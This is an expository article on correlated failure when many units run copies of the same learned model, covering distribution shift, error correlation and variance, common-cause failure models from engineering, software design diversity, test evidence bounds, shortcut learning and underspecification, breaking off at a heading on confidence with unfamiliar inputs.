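# Correlated failure in fleets that run the same learned model

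## What it means for copies of a model to fail together

Correlated failure is the tendency of several machines or institutions to go wrong on the same occasion, or under the same conditions, more often than chance would explain. It matters for artificial intelligence because many machines can run copies of the same model. Training a good model is expensive and copying it costs almost nothing, so a robotaxi company runs one driving system in thousands of cars, a medical supplier sells one image reader to many hospitals, and an army can load one target recogniser into as many drones as it can build. Every copy has the same blind spots as the original.

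A *learned model* is a program whose behaviour developers fit to example data instead of writing it as rules. A *unit* is one deployed machine or institution that acts on the model's output, such as a car, a drone or a hospital. A *fleet* is all the units that run the same model or closely related versions of it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many separate decision-makers relying on one algorithm. The term is an analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to a single shock.

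### How one model becomes many copies

A developer starts with a program that contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a collection of examples, such as street scenes in which people have marked the pedestrians. The training procedure runs an example through the program, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly. It repeats this millions of times. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a pedestrian. The final weights work well on the examples and usually on new cases that resemble them.

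The developer then freezes the weights. In its glossary, the FDA, the US medicines and devices regulator, calls the result a *locked model*, which gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. The developer can copy the model by copying a file.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company trains and updates the model that drives its robotaxis. Engineers first train a large base model and adapt it into a "teacher" that drives well but is too big to run in a car. They then train a smaller "student" model to reproduce what the teacher does, and install the student in the vehicles. An automated critic flags poor driving on the road, engineers turn those episodes into new training data, and the company releases an improved driver once it has passed simulation and a safety review. By this account, the cars improve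 only with each new release, so until then one car's mistake does nothing to prevent another car from making the same one.

A learned model computes its output by arithmetic, so copies with the same weights should produce the same output from the same input. In practice, their outputs can differ. Some systems add randomness on purpose, as a chatbot does when it draws its next word from a set of likely ones. Sensor noise also makes inputs differ, as when the cameras on two cars record the same traffic cone from slightly different angles, with different dirt on the lens.

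The third, more obscure source is rounding. Chips round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that repeat runs on a single device typically match, while runs on different types of chip may not. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that these tiny differences usually don't change the output and matter only when two options are almost tied. Such near-ties are important in long text because each word affects the next, so one changed word can change everything after it. Cooper and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which reasoning models gave diverging answers to almost every problem within about the first 100 word fragments. Where the answers diverged, the two leading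 candidates differed in probability by only a fraction of a percent.

Rounding and sensor noise can make copies of a model give different outputs when it is nearly undecided, but such small differences don't correct the error when the model is confidently wrong. Two cars in a fleet never receive exactly the same image. If the model misreads a whole class of scenes, though, both cars will make the error even when they see different scenes from that class.

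### When the world stops resembling the training data

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training data. Researchers usually classify it by what has changed. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), written for an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, defines the forms in terms of the inputs, X (such as a scan or a patient's age), and the right answer, y (such as the diagnosis).

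*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X), the frequency with which each kind of input turns up. Their example is a hypothetical model that checks speech for early signs of Alzheimer's disease. It was trained on native English speakers in one region, and when it is used nationally, it flags healthy people with unfamiliar accents as impaired. The inputs can also change when the patients do not. In a real case that they cite, a software update to a mammography scanner altered the images slightly, and the rate at which an AI system recalled women for further tests tripled, although the AI model itself had not changed.

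In *label shift*, the mix of cases, P(y), changes, but each kind of case looks the same as before. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* treats this as the natural assumption for diagnosis, since diseases cause symptoms. Flu produces the same cough and fever in an epidemic as in a quiet winter, but a patient with those symptoms is much more likely to have flu during the epidemic. A model trained on data from a quiet winter will call too many of these patients healthy.

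*Concept shift* means that the right answer for the same input changes. In symbols, P(y|X), the probability of an answer given the input, changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray, which a doctor might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), this is the hardest form of shift for any learned model, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between input and answer. A locked model is especially vulnerable, since by definition it keeps giving its old answer.

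These types of shift are less distinct than their names imply. P(y|X) also changes under label shift, as the flu example shows, although flu itself still looks the same. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that a fall in accuracy does not by itself reveal the cause, because any of these shifts can produce it.

The effect of a shift on a fleet also depends on how many copies it reaches. An unusual accent may cause errors at one clinic. A scanner manufacturer's update can reach every clinic that owns the scanner, and the first snow of the year reaches every car in a city on the same morning. Copies fail together when they both share a weakness and meet the condition that exposes it, so a large fleet spread over many climates and customers has some protection that a small fleet in a single city lacks.

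### Average failure rate and joint failure

Suppose ten guards watch one gate, and each misses one intruder in ten. This is their *average failure rate*, the share of decisions a unit gets wrong across all conditions. If their lapses are independent, the chance that an intruder gets past all ten is (1/10)^10, or one in ten billion. Now suppose instead that one instructor taught all ten to look for people on foot, and one intruder in ten comes by bicycle. All ten guards miss the cyclist, so one intruder in ten gets in, the same as with a single guard. Testing each guard separately would give the same average failure rate in both cases, so it wouldn't show whether the guards miss the same intruders.

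The two cases differ in *joint failure*, which means several units failing on the same occasion or under the same conditions. Joint failure also matters when units don't back each other up. Suppose the ten guards stand at ten different gates, and one intruder tries each gate every night. With independent guards, there is one break-in a night on average, about a third of nights pass without any, and five or more happen on roughly one night in six hundred. With identically trained guards, and intruders who all use the same trick on a given night, nine nights in ten pass without a break-in, and on the other night all ten gates fall. The average is still one break-in a night. The two arrangements are equally bad over a year if each break-in means one stolen bicycle, but identical guards are much worse if the gates protect a town that can survive two breaches but not ten.

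Real models fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.5% of the time. If the better model errs only where the worse one does, both are wrong 5% of the time, though each model's accuracy is the same in both cases.

The same work cautions against relying only on *error correlation*, which measures how much more often units fail together than they would by chance and here usually falls between 0 and 1. The researchers had pairs of language models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8%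 to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. If two models each accept many false claims, they will fairly often accept the same ones, even if their errors are unrelated.

### Degrees of sharing

Copies with identical weights have the most in common. They differ only in their sensors, hardware and local settings, such as the score above which a hospital recalls a patient.

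Units can also run different adaptations of one base model, as when several companies buy the same general-purpose model and each trains it further on its own records. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested what they called the component-sharing hypothesis, that the more components systems have in common, the more often all of them will fail the same person. Their tests on a vision model and a language model gave mixed results, which surprised them. The method of adaptation made a large difference. Adding a thin trained layer on top of frozen weights led to more uniform failures than retraining all the weights.

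Sharing only the training data had a more consistent effect in their experiments and made joint failure more common. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) help explain why by separating two sources of error. Some errors come from chance in the training run, such as its random starting numbers, and a second run on the same data may well avoid them. Others come from the data. If a shared dataset happens to contain no member of some small group of qualified applicants, every model trained on it may reject those applicants, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. Correcting such an error takes more data, since rerunning the training does not help much.

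Even models built separately by different companies can make the same errors, perhaps because their training material overlaps. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

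Something similar may be true of self-driving cars. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how both companies now control their vehicles with models trained end to end, from sensor data to driving decisions. This similarity is a reason to check whether the two systems make the same mistakes, but it doesn't prove that they do.

A model can also share a base model with the systems that check it. Waymo's driver, the simulator that tests it and the critic that grades it all descend from the same base model, so a gap in that model could in principle affect both the driver and its tests. Perhaps for this reason, each car also runs a separate layer, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes as an independent, AI-based system that checks every planned path against physical limits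 and traffic law. The most useful figure would be how often the driver and its checkers miss the same thing, but the company doesn't give one.

### Model errors and infrastructure failures

A fleet can also stop for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. Units may depend on the same network, server, power source or update file, and the loss of any of these can halt them all. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that in July 2026, Waymo cars idled in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out, and then blocked the street for hours.

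The recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis in June 2026 followed several incidents in which cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The cars had power and were moving, but they did the wrong thing in a particular kind of scene. The recall shows that the fleet shared a flaw through its driving software, but not whether the flaw lay in learned weights or in rules that engineers wrote by hand.

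A rough test of whether the model is at fault is to imagine one unit alone in the same scene, with a full battery, a good connection and a correctly installed copy of the software, and ask whether it would still err. By this test, an update that corrupts files and leaves cars unable to start is an infrastructure failure. If the update installs correctly but its new weights mean that cars no longer recognise a closed ramp, that is a model error.

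Often too little is known to apply it. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), an article on the site Oddity Central, relays a statement from the traffic police in Wuhan, China, about the night of 31 March 2026. More than 100 robotaxis of the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic that night, and some passengers sat inside for up to 90 minutes. The timing suggests a server outage more than a hundred cars misreading different streets, but that is a guess. A shared model error often doesn't appear in every car at once. If the model mishandles closed ramps, for example, cars may reach their first one on different days, and the failures may look unrelated until somebody compares them.

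Copying a model can still be the right choice, since one repair reaches every copy and one model is easier to audit than fifty. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the usual worries are overstated, at least in hiring, because with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of applicants end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. Their argument depends on that fixed number, and no similar limit applies to how many cars can enter a flooded road in one evening, or how many drones can mistake the same kind of vehicle for a target before someone calls them back. Neither a low average failure rate nor the fact that the units are copies is enough to determine whether a fleet is safe. That requires evidence about when copying turns a tolerable error rate into an intolerable event.

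## What probability theory says about copies

Suppose 1,000 units run the same model. On 99% of days, conditions resemble the training data and each unit has a 0.1% chance of failing. On the other 1% of days, conditions shift, perhaps because the first snow has fallen, and each unit's chance of failing rises to 30%. Averaged over all days, a unit's chance of failing is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30% = 0.399%, or about four failures a day across the fleet. Few days are close to this average, because a normal day has about one failure and a shifted day has about 300.

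These numbers are made up, but a reader can use them to calculate by hand how much risk the average leaves out.

### The variance of the number of failures

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual measure of how widely a count varies. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to picture because it is in the same units as the count.

Let a single unit's result on a given day be X, which is 1 if the unit fails and 0 if it doesn't. The average of X is the average failure rate, p. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the average of X² is also p, and the variance of X is p − p², or p(1 − p).

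The number of failures in a fleet of N units is the sum of N such results. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of units, and there are N(N − 1) such pairs. The covariance of two units is the chance that both fail minus p², the chance that both would fail if they were independent. The error correlation, r, is this covariance divided by p(1 − p), which makes r equal to 0 for independent units and 1 for units that always fail together. Each pair therefore contributes rp(1 − p), and the total is

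variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)rp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r).

The first part, Np(1 − p), is the variance that N independent units would have. The bracket is the multiplier that comes from failing together. It contains N − 1 because every unit has that many others to fail with, so a correlation that looks negligible between two units can dominate a large fleet. With 1,000 units, an r of only 0.01 multiplies the variance by 11. (The formula assumes that all units have the same p and all pairs the same r. In a mixed fleet, one adds up the actual variances and covariances.)

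In the example, two given units both fail with probability 0.1% × 0.1% on a normal day and 30% × 30% = 9% on a shifted one. The average probability over all days is 0.0901%. Independent units with the same average failure rate would both fail only 0.0016% of the time. Dividing the difference, 0.0885%, by p(1 − p) = 0.397% gives an r of about 0.22. The bracket is then about 223, so the variance of the daily count rises from 4 to 888, and its standard deviation rises from 2 failures to about 30.

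The variance also gives an *effective number of independent units*. The share of a fleet that fails on a given day has variance p(1 − p)/N if the units are independent. With correlated units, the share varies as much as it would in an independent fleet of size

N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

In the example, the effective number is 1,000/223, or about 4.5. Ten of these units are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones, and a million are still equivalent to only 4.5, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

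Ross, So and colleagues (2026) express the same relation as a lower limit on a group's risk in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. One part of the variance of the group's average shrinks as members join, and the other part stays the same. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value did not explain. Averaging that part over any number of such models could not reduce its variance below about half that of a single model. These were different models from several companies, so the limit would presumably be higher for copies of one model.

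### Common-cause failure in engineering

Engineers met this problem long before learned models, in plants that install identical pumps as backups for each other. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several components from one shared cause. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a probability model, published by Hughes in 1987, that closely fits copies of a learned model. Hughes considered identical components, such as two emergency cooling pumps, whose environment varies from one occasion to the next. In any one environment the pumps fail independently, but both are more likely to fail in a harsh environment than in a mild one. If one pump fails, the environment is probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail than its average failure rate suggests.

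The 1,000-unit fleet is Hughes's model with two environments. When one unit is known to have failed, there is a 75% chance that the day is a shifted one, which raises the chance that any other given unit has also failed from 0.4% to 23%.

In Hughes's model, the chance that both pumps fail lies between p² and p. It reaches p when every environment breaks either all the pumps or none of them, so a second pump adds no protection. Software copies can come close to that extreme, though *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that small differences between their inputs sometimes help. The paper cites records of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step and survived 82% of software-caused failures that way. It also cites an experiment in which programs that had failed on an input were rerun on a slightly altered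 one. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. The 30% in the example could therefore be far too low or too high for a real model, and finding out requires measuring how wide the model's blind spots are.

The *beta factor*, a cruder tool than Hughes's model, is the probability that when one component fails, the others fail too from a shared cause. Littlewood mentions hardware data that put it between 0.07 and 0.4. Littlewood also repeats a calculation for a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail on at most one demand in 1,000. Each component could fail on 1.8% of demands if failures were independent, but on only about 0.5% with common causes of a realistic size.

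Littlewood doubts that the beta factor stays constant as components improve, because the work that removes ordinary faults may not remove the shared ones. In that case, making each component better would not make the whole system better in proportion. Suppose engineers cut the fleet's failure rate on normal days tenfold, to 0.01%. The average rate falls from 0.399% to 0.31%, but a shifted day still brings 300 failures, so a developer who tracked only the average would see progress even though the worst days were no better. The error correlation rises to 0.29, and the effective number of units drops from 4.5 to 3.5.

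Nuclear analysts in the United States now mostly use a finer set of ratios called *alpha factors*, described in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). For a group of m identical components, the alpha factor for k is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k components fail. For motor-driven pumps, the factor for two pumps failing together is about 1%. It is about 3.5% when analysts count only events with an environmental cause, such as debris, heat or vibration. A failure caused by the pumps' surroundings is therefore more likely to involve two pumps than a failure caused by a fault inside a pump.

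The pump figures are a poor guide to learned models, because two pumps of the same design wear differently, while two copies of a model have identical weights. Ma and colleagues treat redundant software that performs the same function as a separate problem, which the US nuclear regulator and Idaho National Laboratory are still studying. Even for pumps and valves, data are becoming scarcer, because common-cause events in US plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. Fleets of learned models have no comparable database.

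Another engineering model, the *binomial failure rate* model, treats common causes as shocks. An ordinary shock gives each component some chance of failing, and a lethal shock makes them all fail. Kelly and Hemphill compared this model with the beta factor and other methods on simulated plant data. They found it the best when common-cause failures are extremely rare, though it can give estimates that are too low when real failures do not follow its assumptions.

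The distinction between ordinary and lethal shocks matters because p and r can be the same for both. A second fleet of 1,000 units might have about three failures on almost every day, but lose every unit at once on one day in roughly 1,120. Its average failure rate would be 0.399% and its error correlation 0.22, the same as the first fleet's. The first fleet loses 300 units at once three or four times a year, while the second loses all 1,000 about once in three years. An operator who can survive losing 300 units but not 1,000 should much prefer the first, but would need to know how failures are distributed over days to distinguish the two.

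### Versions built separately

One remedy is to have separate teams build the system from scratch instead of copying it. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out for NASA how much this would help with ordinary programs. They doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe the problem and started from individual inputs instead.

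For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the versions that teams might write that would fail on x. Later authors call this the difficulty of the input. If two teams work without any contact, each version is a separate random draw from the possible versions, so both fail on a given x with probability θ(x)². To get the chance that both fail on an input picked at random, one averages θ(x)² over all inputs. The average of a squared quantity is always the square of its average plus its variance, and therefore

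chance that both versions fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The first term is what independence would predict. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that are tossed under the same condition but are otherwise independent. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

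The effect is much larger when failures are concentrated on a few hard inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs cause half of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A version then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If versions failed independently, two would both fail on 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of inputs. The actual rate is 1% × 50% × 50% = 0.25%, a hundred times higher. Two identical copies given the same input would both fail 0.5% of the time, so paying a second team to write its own version only halves the rate of joint failure, whereas it would fall by a factor of 200 if failures were independent.

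Knight and Leveson's experiment confirmed that separately written programs fail together more often than chance would predict. How much this matters depends on the reliability target. Eckhardt and Lee considered versions that each fail on about two inputs in 10,000, and calculated how many, voting by majority, would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. The answer is five if the versions fail independently, but seventeen if difficulty varies across inputs by a plausible amount. If more than half of all possible versions would fail on a given input, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input.

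The result also applies to learned models. Cohen and colleagues consider t models, each trained on its own fresh sample of data, which makes them as independent as training can. If q is the chance that one such model errs on a given input, the chance that all t err on it is q^t. But q varies between inputs, so Eckhardt and Lee's variance term reappears when we average over them.

Probability also explains why rare cases are hard for everyone. A dataset just large enough to contain one member of a rare group on average will contain none about 37% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes three times as much data. Two companies that collect data separately may therefore both have no examples of the same group, simply because it is rare.

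Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all teams find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped that assumption. If one team must use method A and the other method B, each method has its own difficulty for each input, and the variance in the formula gives way to a covariance:

chance that both fail = (average difficulty under A) × (average difficulty under B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

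A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when inputs that are hard under A tend to be easy under B, and the pair then fails together less often than two independent versions would.

An example shows how demanding this is. Suppose each method has its own 1% of hard inputs, on which half of its versions fail. If the two sets don't overlap, the versions never fail together. If the sets share a tenth of their inputs, both versions fail 0.025% of the time, which is a tenth as often as before but ten times as often as if they failed independently. The pair does better than independent versions only if fewer than one in a hundred of the hard inputs are shared.

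Littlewood and colleagues, writing twelve years later, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They still recommend deliberate differences because, if two versions are of equal quality, a pair built by different methods should do at least as well as a pair built by a single method. But if method B is much worse than method A overall, it may fail often enough on A's hard inputs that two versions built by method A would have been safer. They also note that giving two channels different sensors reduces shared sensor failures but doesn't guarantee that faults in the processing will be independent. For example, a camera and a radar may both detect the overturned lorry while the models behind them both fail to recognise it.

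The best way to divide versions among methods depends on how the system combines the versions. Littlewood and Miller proved that when only one of five versions has to work and three methods are available, it is best, other things being equal, to spread the versions as evenly as possible, 2, 2 and 1. They found no comparably simple rule for a vote in which two out of three versions must be right. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the possibility that testing makes each version more reliable but also makes the versions more alike.

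### When correlation increases the harm

Correlation doesn't change the expected total cost when the costs of failures add up, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the failures are correlated. At $1,000 each, failures in the 1,000-unit fleet cost an average of $3,990 a day for any value of r.

Other consequences do depend on it. The table compares the 1,000 copies with 1,000 independent units that have the same average failure rate.

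| | Independent units | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 30 |
| Days with at least one failure | 98% | 64% |
| Days with more than 50 failures | practically none | 1% |
| Average of the squared number of failures | 20 | 904 |

Copies do better if a single failure is as bad as 300, for example because any failure closes an airport for the rest of the day, since their failures are bunched into fewer days. They do much worse if a city can tow 50 stranded cars a day and comes to a standstill beyond that, which happens three or four times a year with copies and practically never with independent units. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, as it might when each stranded car also delays the rescue of the others, copies cause about 45 times as much expected damage as independent units.

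The harm function is convex if each further failure on the same day does more damage than the one before. When harm is convex and the units share good and bad days in the way described here, expected harm is higher for the fleet than for independent units with the same average failure rate. Without a mechanism like this, running different models has drawbacks but no benefit.

Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, sets out the trade-off for farms that take fertilizer advice from a model. Each farm bears a private loss from bad advice, and the total private loss is the sum across farms. Society bears another loss, which grows with the square of the farms' total error, as when everyone over-applies nitrogen at once. If this social loss has no weight, the best policy is for every farm to use the most accurate model, but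 once its weight passes a threshold, some farms should use the second-best model. The threshold is lower when the two models are similarly accurate and when much of each model's error is common to all the farms that use it.

Belgaid found that using a mix of models in five Moroccan crop systems reduced total loss by 11% to 42% while lowering average accuracy by at most 10%. The result depends on assumed values for the weight of the social loss and for how much error is shared, so it illustrates the mechanism without measuring it. The gain disappeared when Belgaid assumed that the different models' shared errors were almost perfectly correlated, because spreading farms across models helps only if the models make different errors.

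Agreement between models is harmless, or even useful, when they are right. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that trading agents built on language models pulled the price closer to its true value as their share of the market grew. But when all the agents read the same misleading commentary, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The price responds to the sum of all orders, and there were no opposing orders to cancel the agents' shared mistake.

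Irreversibility alone doesn't make harm more than additive, since four expected deaths count the same whether they come separately or together. It matters in two other ways. The first is that some losses end the process the average describes. A company might be able to replace four wrecked units a day indefinitely but go bankrupt if it lost 300 in one day, even if it could afford the yearly average. If each day has a 1% chance of such a loss, the company has about a 2.5% chance of lasting a year.

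Correlation also affects the timing of failures. Suppose a flaw will eventually cause 300 failures. If they come one at a time, somebody may investigate after the tenth and prevent the other 290. If they all come on the same evening, the investigation prevents none of them. Losing that warning matters little when the failures are wrongly refused loans, because the lender can reverse all 300 decisions the next morning, but nobody can call back a fired missile. Independent failures give people time to learn, which matters most when they can't repair the damage.

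### How much evidence a clean test provides

If a model's true failure rate is q, the chance that it passes n independent trials without failing is (1 − q)^n. This chance is about 5% when q is 3/n, so a model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than about 95% of such tests. Statisticians therefore say that a model with no failures in n trials has a failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. At that confidence level, 300 trials without a failure support a rate below about 1%, and 3,000 support one below about 0.1%.

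For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so Littlewood and colleagues say it takes about 4,600 clean trials to support a failure rate of one in 1,000, and 46,000 to support one in 10,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind on the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England.

Now suppose the developer loads the model into 1,000 vehicles and sends each of them through the same 20 scenarios without a failure. The log contains 20,000 clean runs, and dividing 3 by 20,000 suggests a failure rate below 0.015%. But if identical copies give identical answers, the first vehicle's 20 runs already contain all the information. The test supports a bound of 3/20, or 15%, which is a thousand times weaker. (The approximation is a little rough for so few trials, and the exact bound is 14%.)

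Extra vehicles can still add information because their inputs differ slightly. A test with one vehicle might miss a scenario that defeats 30% of them, but a test with a thousand is very unlikely to. If r within a scenario is 0.22, each scenario is equivalent to about 4.5 independent trials, and the whole test to about 90. Testing many copies can therefore measure how dangerous each tested scenario is, but not how many dangerous scenarios the test left out.

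The same problem arises in road testing. If the fleet of 1,000 runs for 20 days, there is an 82% chance that none of those days is shifted. The developer would then see about 20 failures in 20,000 unit-days and estimate the failure rate at 0.1%, a quarter of its true value. A standard calculation that treats the unit-days as independent would also give this estimate too narrow a margin of error. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one shifted day, the developer must run the fleet for 299 days, which is the 3/n rule again with 1% as the rate. Adding vehicles in the same city does not shorten this time.

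When copies of a model are spread over many cities with different weather, each city supplies something closer to a separate trial. Large fleets can then reveal rare faults sooner. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of IBM systems in which a third of the faults found were so rare that each would appear about once in 5,000 years of running. Across a thousand machines doing varied work, such a fault could appear in about five years.

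None of these calculations covers conditions that the trials could not have included. The 3/n bound assumes that test cases are drawn from the same distribution as the cases the system will meet in use, so three thousand failure-free trials in summer give no bound on the failure rate in winter. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment and may not hold in another.

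Updates are a further difficulty because a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit in principle to how bad it might be. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the conservative course is to treat a repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last change. For a learned model, new weights can change behaviour anywhere, including in scenes unrelated to the fix. Replaying old scenarios recovers part of the lost evidence, at least for conditions already recorded. For new conditions, if 1% of days are shifted and the fleet receives new weights every 30 days, each release has only about a one in four chance of running on a shifted day before the next release replaces it.

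## Experiments on how one model fails when its inputs change

In the previous section, the fleet's failure rate jumped from 0.1% to 30% on the first day of snow. Those figures were invented, but researchers have measured comparable jumps in real models by training them on one kind of data and testing them on another. Their experiments also show that models fail in several ways when their inputs change, and that some of these failures are much harder to notice than others.

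### Why fitting past data gives no guarantee elsewhere

Training strengthens any rule that produces right answers on the training sample, whether or not the rule holds elsewhere, because it adjusts the weights using only that sample.

Developers usually set aside a random part of the data before training and measure the model's accuracy on it afterwards. This test catches a model that has only memorised its examples. But a random split leaves the same coincidences in both parts, so a model that relies on a coincidence also passes.

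*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures that followed this pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A person would use shape because people already know what stars and moons are, but shape, position and size all fit the training pictures equally well.

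Pictures that broke the pattern would have helped, but even a million more with the same layout would not have. The network's design also matters. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image, so it could not have used position in this way. Researchers call such built-in leanings *inductive bias*, and they help determine which of several equally successful rules a model learns.

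### Shortcut learning

A *shortcut* is a rule that does well on the standard test but fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and their co-authors cite a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

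An earlier paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), measured how strongly image models rely on surface texture as a shortcut for recognising objects. The researchers generated 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People sorted the images into 16 categories, as did four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the surface, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three ranged from 17% to 43%.

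The researchers then replaced the surfaces in ImageNet images with the styles of randomly chosen paintings and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. It chose the shape 81% of the time. Since the design was the same, the original preference must have come largely from the training data. The new network coped better with every distortion they tried except blur, although it had not trained on any of them. It was less accurate on ordinary photographs, but a version trained on both sets and then on ordinary photographs alone lost no accuracy.

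Texture is enough to identify the object in most photographs, so ordinary testing did not reveal the shortcut. Current robot models can have a similar weakness. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) describes how a robot can pick up a named object because that object usually sits in the same place. If someone swapped two objects, the robot would grasp the wrong one, much as in the experiment with stars and moons, but this weakness doesn't show while the objects stay in their usual places.

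### Underspecification

If a shortcut is the rule that works best on the training data, a model trained again on that data will probably learn the same shortcut. Often, though, several rules work equally well, and chance determines which one the model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere.

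They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They also took a much larger model, BiT, which had already been trained on 300 million images, and ran its final stage of training 30 times from different random starts. They tested all the models on ImageNet-C, which adds distortions to the ordinary test photographs, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between its members in brackets, in percentage points. The ImageNet-C results are for the strongest distortions.

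| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 ResNets had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. If accuracy on the pixelated photographs followed a bell curve, about one network in twenty would differ from the average by almost five percentage points or more. A developer could not have picked the better networks in advance, because small differences in accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict accuracy on distorted ones.

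D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the final training stage, then tested them on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test. Two versions had predicted probabilities that were about equally reliable on the four familiar camera types but differed markedly in reliability on the new one.

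The averages in the table fall by much more than the individual networks differ from each other, so most of the loss in this experiment was common to all the networks, and a better random seed would have recovered little of it. The smaller differences between networks still matter for a fleet. If a developer trains one model and copies it into 1,000 cars, every car has the same network, whether that seed turned out well or badly.

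### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

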